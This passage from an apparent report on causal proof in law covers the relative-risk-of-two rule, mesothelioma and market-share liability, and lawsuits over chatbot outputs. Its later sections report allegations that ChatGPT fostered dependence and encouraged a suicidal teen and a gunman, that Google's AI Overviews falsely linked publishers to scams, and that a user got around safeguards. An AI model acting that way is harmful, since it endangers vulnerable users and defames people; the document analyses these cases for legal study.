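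The Supreme Court of Texas reached a similar result in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), overturning a jury's award to a girl with a limb defect. It explained the rule with an imaginary drug. If 6 in 1,000 people get a disease without the drug and 9 in 1,000 get it with the drug, then 6 of every 9 cases among users would have happened anyway, so the drug probably did not cause a given user's disease.

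This reasoning assumes that the drug never protects anyone. Dawid and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a relative risk below 2 does not show that the probability of causation is below one half. The federal court's claim that such a relative risk tends to disprove causation is therefore wrong as a general rule. The error may have mattered little in the Bendectin cases, because the evidence that the drug caused any defects was very weak.

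Both courts left room for exceptions. The federal judges accepted that a study with a relative risk below 2 could help a claimant who differed from the people in it. For example, if drinking also causes a defect, a mother who doesn't drink could ask for a comparison among non-drinkers only, which might show a relative risk above 2. The Texas judges denied that 2 was a strict test. Even with a high relative risk, claimants had to show that they resembled the people in the studies, with a similar dose and timing, and had to rule out other plausible causes.

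Later courts sometimes applied the rule more rigidly. Tortini quotes a 2004 federal ruling on silicone breast implants that a relative risk above 2 "is needed" to draw conclusions about a specific person from studies of populations. An English judge used the same threshold in *XYZ v. Schering* (2002), a group claim about blood clots and contraceptive pills. He put the relative risk at about 1.7, and the claims failed.

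### Courts that refuse a fixed threshold

In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected a strict requirement that the relative risk exceed 2. A man who had worked with asbestos insulation died of colon cancer, and studies of such workers found a relative risk below 2. The plaintiff's experts also relied on his heavy exposure and the absence of other known risk factors. The court treated the relative risk as one piece of evidence among several and sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider.

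The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, took a similar position in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The Institute describes requiring proof of a doubled risk as usually inappropriate. It holds that once there is adequate evidence that an exposure can cause the disease, both sides should be free to use all the evidence to argue about whether it caused the individual's disease.

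The dispute affects what evidence a jury sees. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, warns its members that defendants may try to have studies excluded by claiming that they must show a doubling of risk. If a judge excludes a study with a relative risk of 1.6, the jury can't combine it with a medical history or a genetic test. A judge can avoid this by admitting the study and deciding afterwards whether all the evidence together is enough.

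Courts can't simply adopt the conclusions of regulators or scientists. Judge Jack Weinstein, quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), observed that an agency may ban a substance even if it is very unlikely to cause harm, whereas a claimant must show a probability above 50%. Scientists may also call a substance toxic when they are uncertain, because wrongly clearing it would be worse than wrongly condemning it, according to material published by the National Academies. Such a judgement can be a sensible precaution but still be poor evidence about one person's illness.

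### When an exposure brings a harm forward

Against the doubling rule, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised the deeper objection that many exposures may act mainly by making a disease occur earlier, rather than by creating new cases. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause as something that was necessary for the disease "at the moment it occurred". By this definition, an exposure that makes a cancer occur five years earlier than it otherwise would have is a cause of that cancer.

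Suppose a disease becomes twice as common with every ten years of age, and an exposure makes every case appear exactly five years early. People who were exposed would then have the same rate at 50 that unexposed people have at 55.

| Age | New cases per 100,000 a year without the exposure | With the exposure | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 20 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 70 | 40 | 57 | 1.4 |

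The formula 1 − 1/RR gives a probability of causation of 0.29, although the exposure made every case occur earlier. The same table would result if the exposure caused 29% of the cases among the exposed and had no effect on the rest. More data of this kind could never show which is true.

The formula is correct if the outcome is "ill by the age of 70". PN is then 0.29, because 71% of the exposed people who were ill by that age would also have been ill by then without the exposure. If the outcome is "ill as early as this", PN is 1. So PN depends on the harm criterion, as it can with a language model. If a jailbreak obtains an answer at noon in one attempt, and plain requests would have obtained it by evening, the jailbreak was necessary for having the answer at noon but not for having it that day.

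In Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), Schachtman defends the doubling rule by arguing that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks within specific periods after the first exposure. This would help if an exposure caused a burst of early cases, because the relative risk in that period could be well above 2. It doesn't help in the example above, where the relative risk is 1.4 at every age.

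The burden of proof provides a better defence. The claimant has to show that causation is more probable than not, and evidence that only places the probability between 0.29 and 1 is not enough. A judge can therefore reject the claim without finding that the exposure was probably harmless to the claimant. This justifies asking for more than a relative risk of 1.4, such as biological evidence that the exposure speeds up a disease already under way, but not refusing to hear that evidence because the relative risk is below 2.

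Early onset cannot support the Bendectin claims, because limbs form during pregnancy and the drug could not have brought forward a defect that would otherwise have appeared years later. PN could exceed the formula's value only if Bendectin prevented defects in some babies, and nobody had good evidence of that.

A claimant who proves that an exposure made an illness start earlier may still not recover damages for the whole illness. If the illness started five years early, a court might award damages only for those five years.

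### The English exception for mesothelioma

The but-for test has a different problem in cases of mesothelioma, a fatal cancer usually caused by asbestos. Many workers breathed asbestos dust at several companies over several decades. Ross explains that a popular medical theory at the time of the main English cases held that a single fibre could cause the disease. Nobody could tell which company's fibre had caused a worker's cancer.

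If two employers had exposed a worker equally, the probability that each had caused the disease was exactly one half, but the worker had to show more than one half. With three employers, it was one third. Even if every employer had been negligent and one of them had certainly caused the disease, none would have to pay. A worker's claim against each employer became weaker as the number of negligent employers increased.

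In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made an exception that let a claimant with mesothelioma succeed by proving that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease. The Lords did not decide how much each employer should pay until *Barker v. Corus* (2006), when they limited each one's liability to its share of the risk. Under that rule, a worker would have lost the shares owed by employers that had gone out of business. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within months, so a claimant can now recover full damages from any one responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others.

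In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court considered how far the exception goes. Enid Costello had worked in the offices of a factory that released asbestos dust, and she had also breathed the small amounts in the area's air. The trial judge estimated that the factory had raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18%, from about 24 in a million to 28. A relative risk of 1.18 gives a lower limit on PN of only 0.15. The company argued that when only one employer was negligent, the claimant should have to show that the employer had doubled the risk. The Court disagreed and held the company liable in full, because an 18% increase was material.

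The exception replaces the but-for question, so Costello's family did not have to prove, and did not prove, that the factory probably caused her cancer. English courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis.

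The difference is hard to justify by probability alone, since both claimants had faced an increased risk and neither could show causation on the balance of probabilities. A better justification is that the ordinary rule would have defeated nearly every mesothelioma claimant who had worked for several employers, however negligent those employers were, and better evidence would never become available.

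### Can statistics alone prove a case?

Philosophers have long discussed a simpler case, in which a negligently driven bus injures a pedestrian and the only evidence about who owned it is that the Blue Bus Company runs 65% of the buses on that road. The company is more likely than not responsible, but most people think it would be wrong to make it pay. Ross adds a criminal version in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. A prisoner picked at random from the 100 is 99% likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict that prisoner.

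One common explanation is that bare, or "naked", statistics are not sensitive to the truth. The figure would still have been 65% if the bus had belonged to another company, whereas an eyewitness who saw a blue bus would probably have reported something different if the bus had been red. Other philosophers say that naked statistics lack the right causal connection to the event, or can't provide knowledge of it.

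Relative risks have the same problem. A study's relative risk of 3 would be the same whether or not the drug caused this claimant's illness. Wright accepts that group statistics are useful for betting on what happened, but argues that only evidence specific to the case can show that a general causal law operated in it. He reads the judgments in *Sienkiewicz* as support for this view.

Ross replies that a blanket ban on bare statistics is also unjust. A rule of evidence applies to every similar case, so rejecting bare statistics means that every injured person in this position loses. In the asbestos workers' cases, a ban would have protected profitable companies that had shown little concern for their employees' safety. Ross also notes that eyewitness testimony, which courts routinely accept, can be less reliable than statistics.

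This reply is persuasive where all the defendants were negligent and no better evidence could exist, as with mesothelioma. It is weaker in the bus case, because there is usually other evidence about a road accident, such as damage to the bus, route schedules or witnesses, and a court can reasonably expect the claimant to look for it.

Sampling a language model falls between these cases. An investigator who reruns the exact request measures harm rates for that request, which are far more specific than a company's share of the traffic. But the samples would be the same whether or not the document was necessary in the logged run. Someone who accepts Wright's view would want evidence from the run itself, such as a saved summary that repeats the document's advice.

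### Paying a share of every claim

American courts faced a gap like the asbestos one with DES, a drug linked to cancer in the daughters of women who took it. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and by the time the daughters fell ill, most could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The evidence for general causation was strong, and it was often clear that DES had caused a daughter's cancer, but no company was more likely than not to have made the pills her mother took.

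In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed a claimant to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each company would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills. A company with 10% of the market would pay a tenth of every claim, so its total payments over many claims should roughly match the harm its own pills had caused.

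We can see the effect by applying three possible rules to 100 accidents like the bus accident, 65 of which Blue Bus caused.

| Rule | Blue Bus pays for | The other companies pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is more likely than not responsible pays in full | 100 accidents | 0 |
| Bare statistics are never enough | 0 | 0 |
| Each company pays its share of every claim | 65 | 35 |

The first rule produces the most correct verdicts, but it makes Blue Bus pay for accidents that its rivals caused and gives the rivals no reason to drive more carefully. Sharing liability makes each company's total payments match the harm it caused, although every judgment makes a company pay for an accident it may not have caused.

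New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It divided liability by share of the national market and held that a company must pay even if it can prove it didn't make the pills the claimant's mother took. Liability there depends on how much risk a company created across the country, and the claimant doesn't have to show that the company caused the injury.

Market-share liability works for DES because the pills were interchangeable, so each company's sales are a fair measure of its share of the risk. Asbestos products vary in how dangerous they are, and many courts have refused to apply the method to them.

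### The rule for American nuclear workers

Congress took another approach to workers who developed cancer after making nuclear weapons. Under a law passed in 2000, they receive $150,000 and medical care if their cancer was "at least as likely as not" the result of radiation at work. Scientists at a federal agency reconstruct the worker's dose from old records, and a computer program then calculates the probability of causation:

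probability of causation = ERR / (1 + ERR)

ERR is the excess relative risk, which is the relative risk minus 1, so this is the familiar formula 1 − 1/RR.

Neither the dose nor the risk from a given dose is known exactly. Much of the evidence about risk comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received a large dose at once, whereas most of the workers received small doses over many years. The program therefore repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range of plausible values. The government pays if the upper 99% credibility limit reaches 50%, meaning that at least 1% of the results are 50% or higher.

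The table shows two invented workers, each with a central ERR estimate of 0.1. The spread is the factor by which the true value could easily be higher or lower (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale).

| Spread of the estimates | Central estimate of the probability | Upper 99% limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 9% | 33% | no payment |
| Factor of 3 | 9% | 56% | payment |

The second worker is paid only because scientists know less about the case. In an ordinary lawsuit, the claimant has the burden of proof, so poor evidence counts against the claimant. Here it counts against the government, which exposed the workers, often without their knowledge, and was responsible for the records. If the central estimate is right, radiation caused the cancer in about 9 of every 100 workers like the second, but all 100 are paid. Congress accepted many mistaken payments so that few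 workers with cancers caused by radiation would be refused.

When the records are too poor to estimate a dose, the government can place a group of workers in a special category. Members with any of 22 listed cancers then receive payment without a calculation. A British scheme for nuclear workers pays part of the full award when the probability is as low as 20%.

The American rule allows generously for uncertainty in the dose and the relative risk, but it doesn't address Greenland and Robins's objection. If radiation makes some cancers occur earlier, the formula can understate the probability that radiation affected a worker's illness, and the credibility limit doesn't account for this. A court that used the rule for other harms would have to account for the range for PN as well as the uncertainty about the rates.

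### How an expert could present a range

Dawid and colleagues imagine how a lawsuit over benfluorex, the diabetes drug that France withdrew, might use such evidence. A woman with unexplained heart valve disease sues the manufacturer. Her expert testifies that the drug can cause the disease, and the company's expert replies that its trials found no sign that it does. Both experts have addressed general causation, but the court still has to decide what caused her illness.

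In one study the woman's expert cites, 19 of 27 patients with unexplained valve disease had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of 54 patients without unexplained valve disease. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of a related drug, the odds ratio was 17.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 83. An odds ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease is rare, so the lower limit on PN is about 0.94, or 0.71 at the low end of the confidence interval. The larger study described earlier gives a lower limit of 0.68. The expert could report these figures with an upper limit of 1, and explain that they assume the adjustments removed the other differences between the groups and the woman resembles the patients in the studies.

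Dawid and colleagues distinguish the witness, who supplies the evidence, from the judge or jury, who must assess the uncertainty. The expert in this example would not have to choose a single figure inside the range. The court could focus on whether the two assumptions hold, because if both do, every value in the range is above one half. In the earlier case of a document that made bad advice somewhat more common, an expert could justify only a range of 0.33 to 1, and the claimant would need further evidence to win.

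The court also has to decide what to compare the actual outcome with, which Dawid and colleagues regard as partly a matter of policy. When American states sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could have argued that smoking saves money because smokers die younger. Courts usually refused to hear this defence. They compared the actual costs with those of an imagined population that lived just as long but smoked less and was healthier, even though people who smoke less would be expected to live longer.

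## How have courts treated harmful outputs that a user prompted?

A chatbot writes nothing until someone prompts it, so a company sued over an output can argue that the user is responsible. Courts have dealt with this argument most directly in copyright cases, where they must decide who made a copy. In personal injury cases, the parties also dispute how the output affected the person who read it. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answers caused someone's death.

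### Who makes a copy?

In the leading American case, *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), film and television companies sued the cable company Cablevision for storing its customers' recordings on its own servers instead of in boxes in their homes. A federal appeals court ruled that the customer made each copy by pressing the record button, and that the company's machines only carried out the command automatically. Under this rule, direct infringement requires "volitional conduct", meaning an act that itself makes the copy. Similarly, the owner of a shop with a self-service photocopier does not make the customers' copies.

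The court could not have reached this result with the but-for test, because the copy required both the customer's command and the company's servers. The probability of necessity (PN) was therefore 1 for both. Courts use the volitional conduct rule to choose between but-for causes. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), another federal appeals court described the rule as a form of proximate cause, which requires a cause to be connected closely enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible.

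A chatbot fits the rule less well because the model supplies the words in response to the user's question, whereas Cablevision's machine copied exactly the programme its customer chose. In a dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Antonin Scalia contrasted a copy shop with a video-on-demand service, which chooses the films it offers. A chatbot seems closer to the on-demand service when the user asks a general question, and closer to the copy shop when the user pastes in the start of an article and asks for the rest.

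The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and filed 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used deceptive prompts that included parts of the articles. The Times said it had been looking for evidence of copying. In April 2025 the judge let most of the copyright claims continue and left the question of who made the copies for later.

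Both sides could be right about causation. Here are some invented rates at which a model reproduces a long passage from one article.

| Prompt | Article in the training data | Article not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question about the subject | 0.0001 | practically 0 |
| The article's opening lines and a request to continue | 0.30 | practically 0 |

When the second prompt produces a copy, PN is practically 1 for the training data and at least 0.9997 for using the contrived prompt instead of the ordinary question. OpenAI's argument that normal users don't write such prompts therefore doesn't show that training on the article was unnecessary for the copy. The argument is more relevant to how much the newspaper was harmed, which depends on how often ordinary readers get its text from ChatGPT.

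In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, which could help to answer that. But even if 20 million randomly chosen messages contained no copied passage, the true rate could still be about 1.8 in 10 million, by the formula used earlier for baseline samples. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 20 billion messages a week. At that volume, about 3,700 copies a week would be consistent with finding none in the sample.

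### Song lyrics and false summaries in Munich

A German court has ruled on whether the user or the developer is responsible when a chatbot reproduces song lyrics in response to a prompt. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the prompts were simple user queries. OpenAI argued that its models store only patterns learned from all their training data, and that a user who prompts the model creates the output and is responsible for it.

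The court ruled largely for GEMA in November 2025. It compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and, as PwC's *LG München* explains, ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. In this report's terms, p0 is practically zero for a model that never saw the lyrics, so PN for the training data is practically 1.

This reasoning doesn't rule out the prompt as a cause, because ChatGPT would not have produced the lyrics if nobody had asked. The court needed a separate reason to hold OpenAI responsible, and according to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, that reason was that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user. A prompt that supplied half a song might lead to a different result. The ruling was not final, and the European Audiovisual Observatory considered an appeal very likely.

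In 2026 a Munich court also issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. For certain searches, the summaries had falsely connected two publishers to scams. Techdirt's *Liability stories* reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content, which made Google directly liable. The model had apparently confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages contained these claims.

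Google therefore could not say that it was merely passing on someone else's false claim. The court's finding concerns who is legally responsible for the words and does not establish which input produced them. The linked pages could still have been but-for causes, just as harmless Wikipedia paragraphs can be necessary for an unsafe answer.

### A summary of an article about dolphins

The EU's highest court is considering its first case about generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google for reusing its articles in answers from the chatbot now called Gemini. A Hungarian court referred the dispute there in April 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists it as still under deliberation.

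One of Like Company's sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini to summarise the site's article about "Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake". Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. Rijo calls the user unknown, but Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, writes that Like Company wrote the prompt itself to test the system. If so, this example, like those from the New York Times, doesn't show what ordinary readers obtain.

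The prompt already contained the main facts of the story, so Gemini might have written much the same answer without retrieving the article, by expanding the prompt and inventing the rest. An investigator could test this by sending the same prompt many times with the article blocked. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, did not have such a test, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the articles as having "presumably been used" for the answers.

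*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release of 3 November from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the Advocate General's advice that a chatbot may repeat facts from the news. Under that advice, its answer can infringe the publisher's right to control copying if the chatbot got around a barrier such as a paywall, or if the answer recognisably reuses the article's wording to the point that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not seem to meet this test.

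A separate right covers making articles available to the public. A chatbot's answer generally infringes this right only if the publisher's wording is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers about the article. One bad output can't show that, so a publisher would need something like a harm rate measured over many prompts.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for such uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them. A provider could therefore be liable even when the user's prompt was also necessary to produce the output. The opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later.

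### What the families and OpenAI argue

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users engaged and emotionally dependent, and released it after too little safety testing. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said in a November 2025 filing that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It added that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI also attributed the harm to "misuse", arguing that he had broken its terms of use, including a ban on getting around safeguards. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as it was designed to work.

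Many similar suits have followed. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents claimants, announced three on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversations with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering.

In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

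The table sorts these arguments by the link they concern.

| Argument | Made by | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The user got around the safeguards | OpenAI, in Raine | Input to output |
| The model's design produced the harmful answers | The families | Input to output |
| The chatbot repeatedly told the user to seek help | OpenAI, in Raine | Output to injury |
| The user was at risk long before using the chatbot | OpenAI, in Raine | Output to injury |
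| The user had no earlier mental health problems | The Habib family | Output to injury |
| The company could not have known what the user planned | OpenAI, in the Florida case | Foreseeability and duty, not but-for causation |

Sampling can help test the link between input and output. An investigator with the chat history could send each logged conversation to the original model and to a version without the disputed design feature, then compare how often each gives harmful answers. But the user wrote each message partly in response to earlier answers. If the investigator keeps those messages fixed, the comparison measures the feature's effect on individual answers but misses its effect on how the conversation developed over several months.

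Sampling cannot show how a person would have acted after reading different answers. OpenAI's point about earlier risk is relevant but doesn't settle this. Suppose the answers double one person's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and another's from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. If nothing else differs between the compared cases, the lower limit on PN is 0.50 for both people, although the second was already at far greater risk. The limit depends on the proportional change in risk, and the parties have no measurement of that for Adam Raine.

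The Habib family argues by elimination, so their argument has the same limits as differential etiology in drug cases. Tech Justice Law says that police investigated and found no family or emotional cause for the death.

General figures about users can't fill the gap either. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 630,000 people if 900 million use ChatGPT. That rate is roughly p1, but we don't know p0, the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

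California's standard jury instruction asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The conduct need not be the only cause, but it normally doesn't count if the same harm would have occurred without it. So OpenAI can't win just by showing that Adam Raine had other problems. But the family has to establish the whole chain from the design to the death. If its two links were independent and each had a probability of 0.7, the chain would have a probability of 0.49, just short of the ordinary "more likely than not" standard.

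### Where the cases stand

The San Francisco court has grouped many of the pending lawsuits under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and Tech Justice Law expects its three new suits to join them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (1 December 2026) says the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In the Florida State University case, the court could accept OpenAI's argument about duty and dismiss the suit without considering what ChatGPT's answers caused.

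The best-known earlier ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge refused to dismiss the case and, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains, accepted that product liability law may apply to the chatbot. This ruling didn't decide causation either, because at that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

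Hilbert describes a related social media case in which a jury awarded damages against Meta and Google over the design of Instagram and YouTube. That case concerned product features such as beauty filters and designs that keep people watching, so it doesn't show how a jury would treat a chatbot's answers to the claimant's own prompts.

### Who has to prove the link?

When the evidence leaves a wide range for PN, the result can depend on which side has the burden of proof. The table uses the three earlier worked cases and assumes that a court decides on PN alone, with a threshold of one half.

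| Range for PN | Claimant must prove causation | Defendant must disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 to 1 | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
| 0.33 to 1 | Defendant wins | Claimant wins |
| 0.33 to 0.44 | Defendant wins | Defendant wins |

The European Commission proposed shifting part of this burden in its AI Liability Directive of 2022. A court would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if the claimant showed three things:

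- The defendant had breached a relevant duty of care.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output.
- The output had caused the damage.

The presumption covered only the link from input to output. A claimant like the Raine family would still have had to prove the link from output to injury, which is often harder. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only where the court thought it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link from input to output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

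The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further in one respect, because it can require a court to presume that a defect caused the injury itself. It treats software as a product and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants don't have to prove that the producer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. It must also presume the causal link if the claimant has proved the defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. The rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so they won't apply to most of the outputs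 discussed here.

The directive does not define "likely" numerically. If it meant more probable than not, the presumption would add almost nothing to the ordinary standard of proof. Courts will probably accept a lower probability, and the second row of the table shows why this matters.

Developers have the model, the logs and the means to draw thousands of samples, which is a good reason to put the burden on them. Doing so also gives them a reason to keep the records that a replay needs. But once the two harm rates are known, more sampling can't narrow a range of 0.33 to 1. A developer that saved everything and ran every test could still be unable to rebut the presumption, even if its product had not caused the harm. Shifting the burden in such a case is a decision about who should bear the loss when causation is uncertain, as it was for the nuclear workers.

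California made a smaller change with a 2025 law, AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (DLA Piper, 2026). Air Canada had tried a similar defense after its chatbot promised a customer a discount, arguing unsuccessfully that the bot was a separate legal entity (Schneier on Security, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). AB 316 still allows defendants to offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so OpenAI would still be able to make its main arguments in the Raine case.

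### How mock jurors divide the fault

If a court finds that both the user's prompt and the company's conduct contributed to an injury, a jury may have to assign each a percentage of the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how 199 Americans recruited online would divide it. After learning simplified legal tests for carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability, each participant judged two of four invented accidents involving a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

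In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both accidents, 36% blamed the AI system at least once. They did so in about 37% to 40% of judgments when the deployer had contributed to the harm, compared with 10% to 16% when it had not.

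The table shows how three participants reassigned the AI's share in the leaked manuscript case. All three had begun with the same percentages.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second phase, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

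Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. B increased everyone else's share in proportion, and C moved blame from the AI and the deployer to the victim and the user. Nguyen and colleagues call any such shift away from the deployer "blame leakage". If the deployer should have absorbed the AI's entire share, a view Nguyen and colleagues say they don't necessarily hold, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). If proportional rescaling like B's is acceptable, it occurred in 26 of 95 (27%).

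People agreed more about who was most at fault than about percentages. The researchers asked whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and had been able to prevent it. When one party ranked above another on these questions, it received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares. But when the answers were the same for two parties, their shares were within 10 percentage points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% under shuffling. So a jury's 60–40 split is poor evidence of how much each side contributed to the harm.

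Unlike a real jury, the participants also didn't have to work out from harm rates or expert testimony whether a prompt had been necessary, because the descriptions specified what each party had done to bring about the harm.

In the last phase, some participants learned about legal rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to what someone pays. Under one such rule, contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault gets nothing. A calculator on the screen showed the financial effect of each answer. Few people changed their fault percentages enough to cross a threshold, and those who did gave other reasons.

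Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the full award from either the company or the user. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the user has no money. Under participant C's percentages, the victim would receive $30,000 if each party paid only its own share, and $75,000 under joint liability. Joint liability would make up for fault shifted from the AI to a penniless user, but not for fault shifted to the victim, who would have received $90,000 under participant A's percentages.
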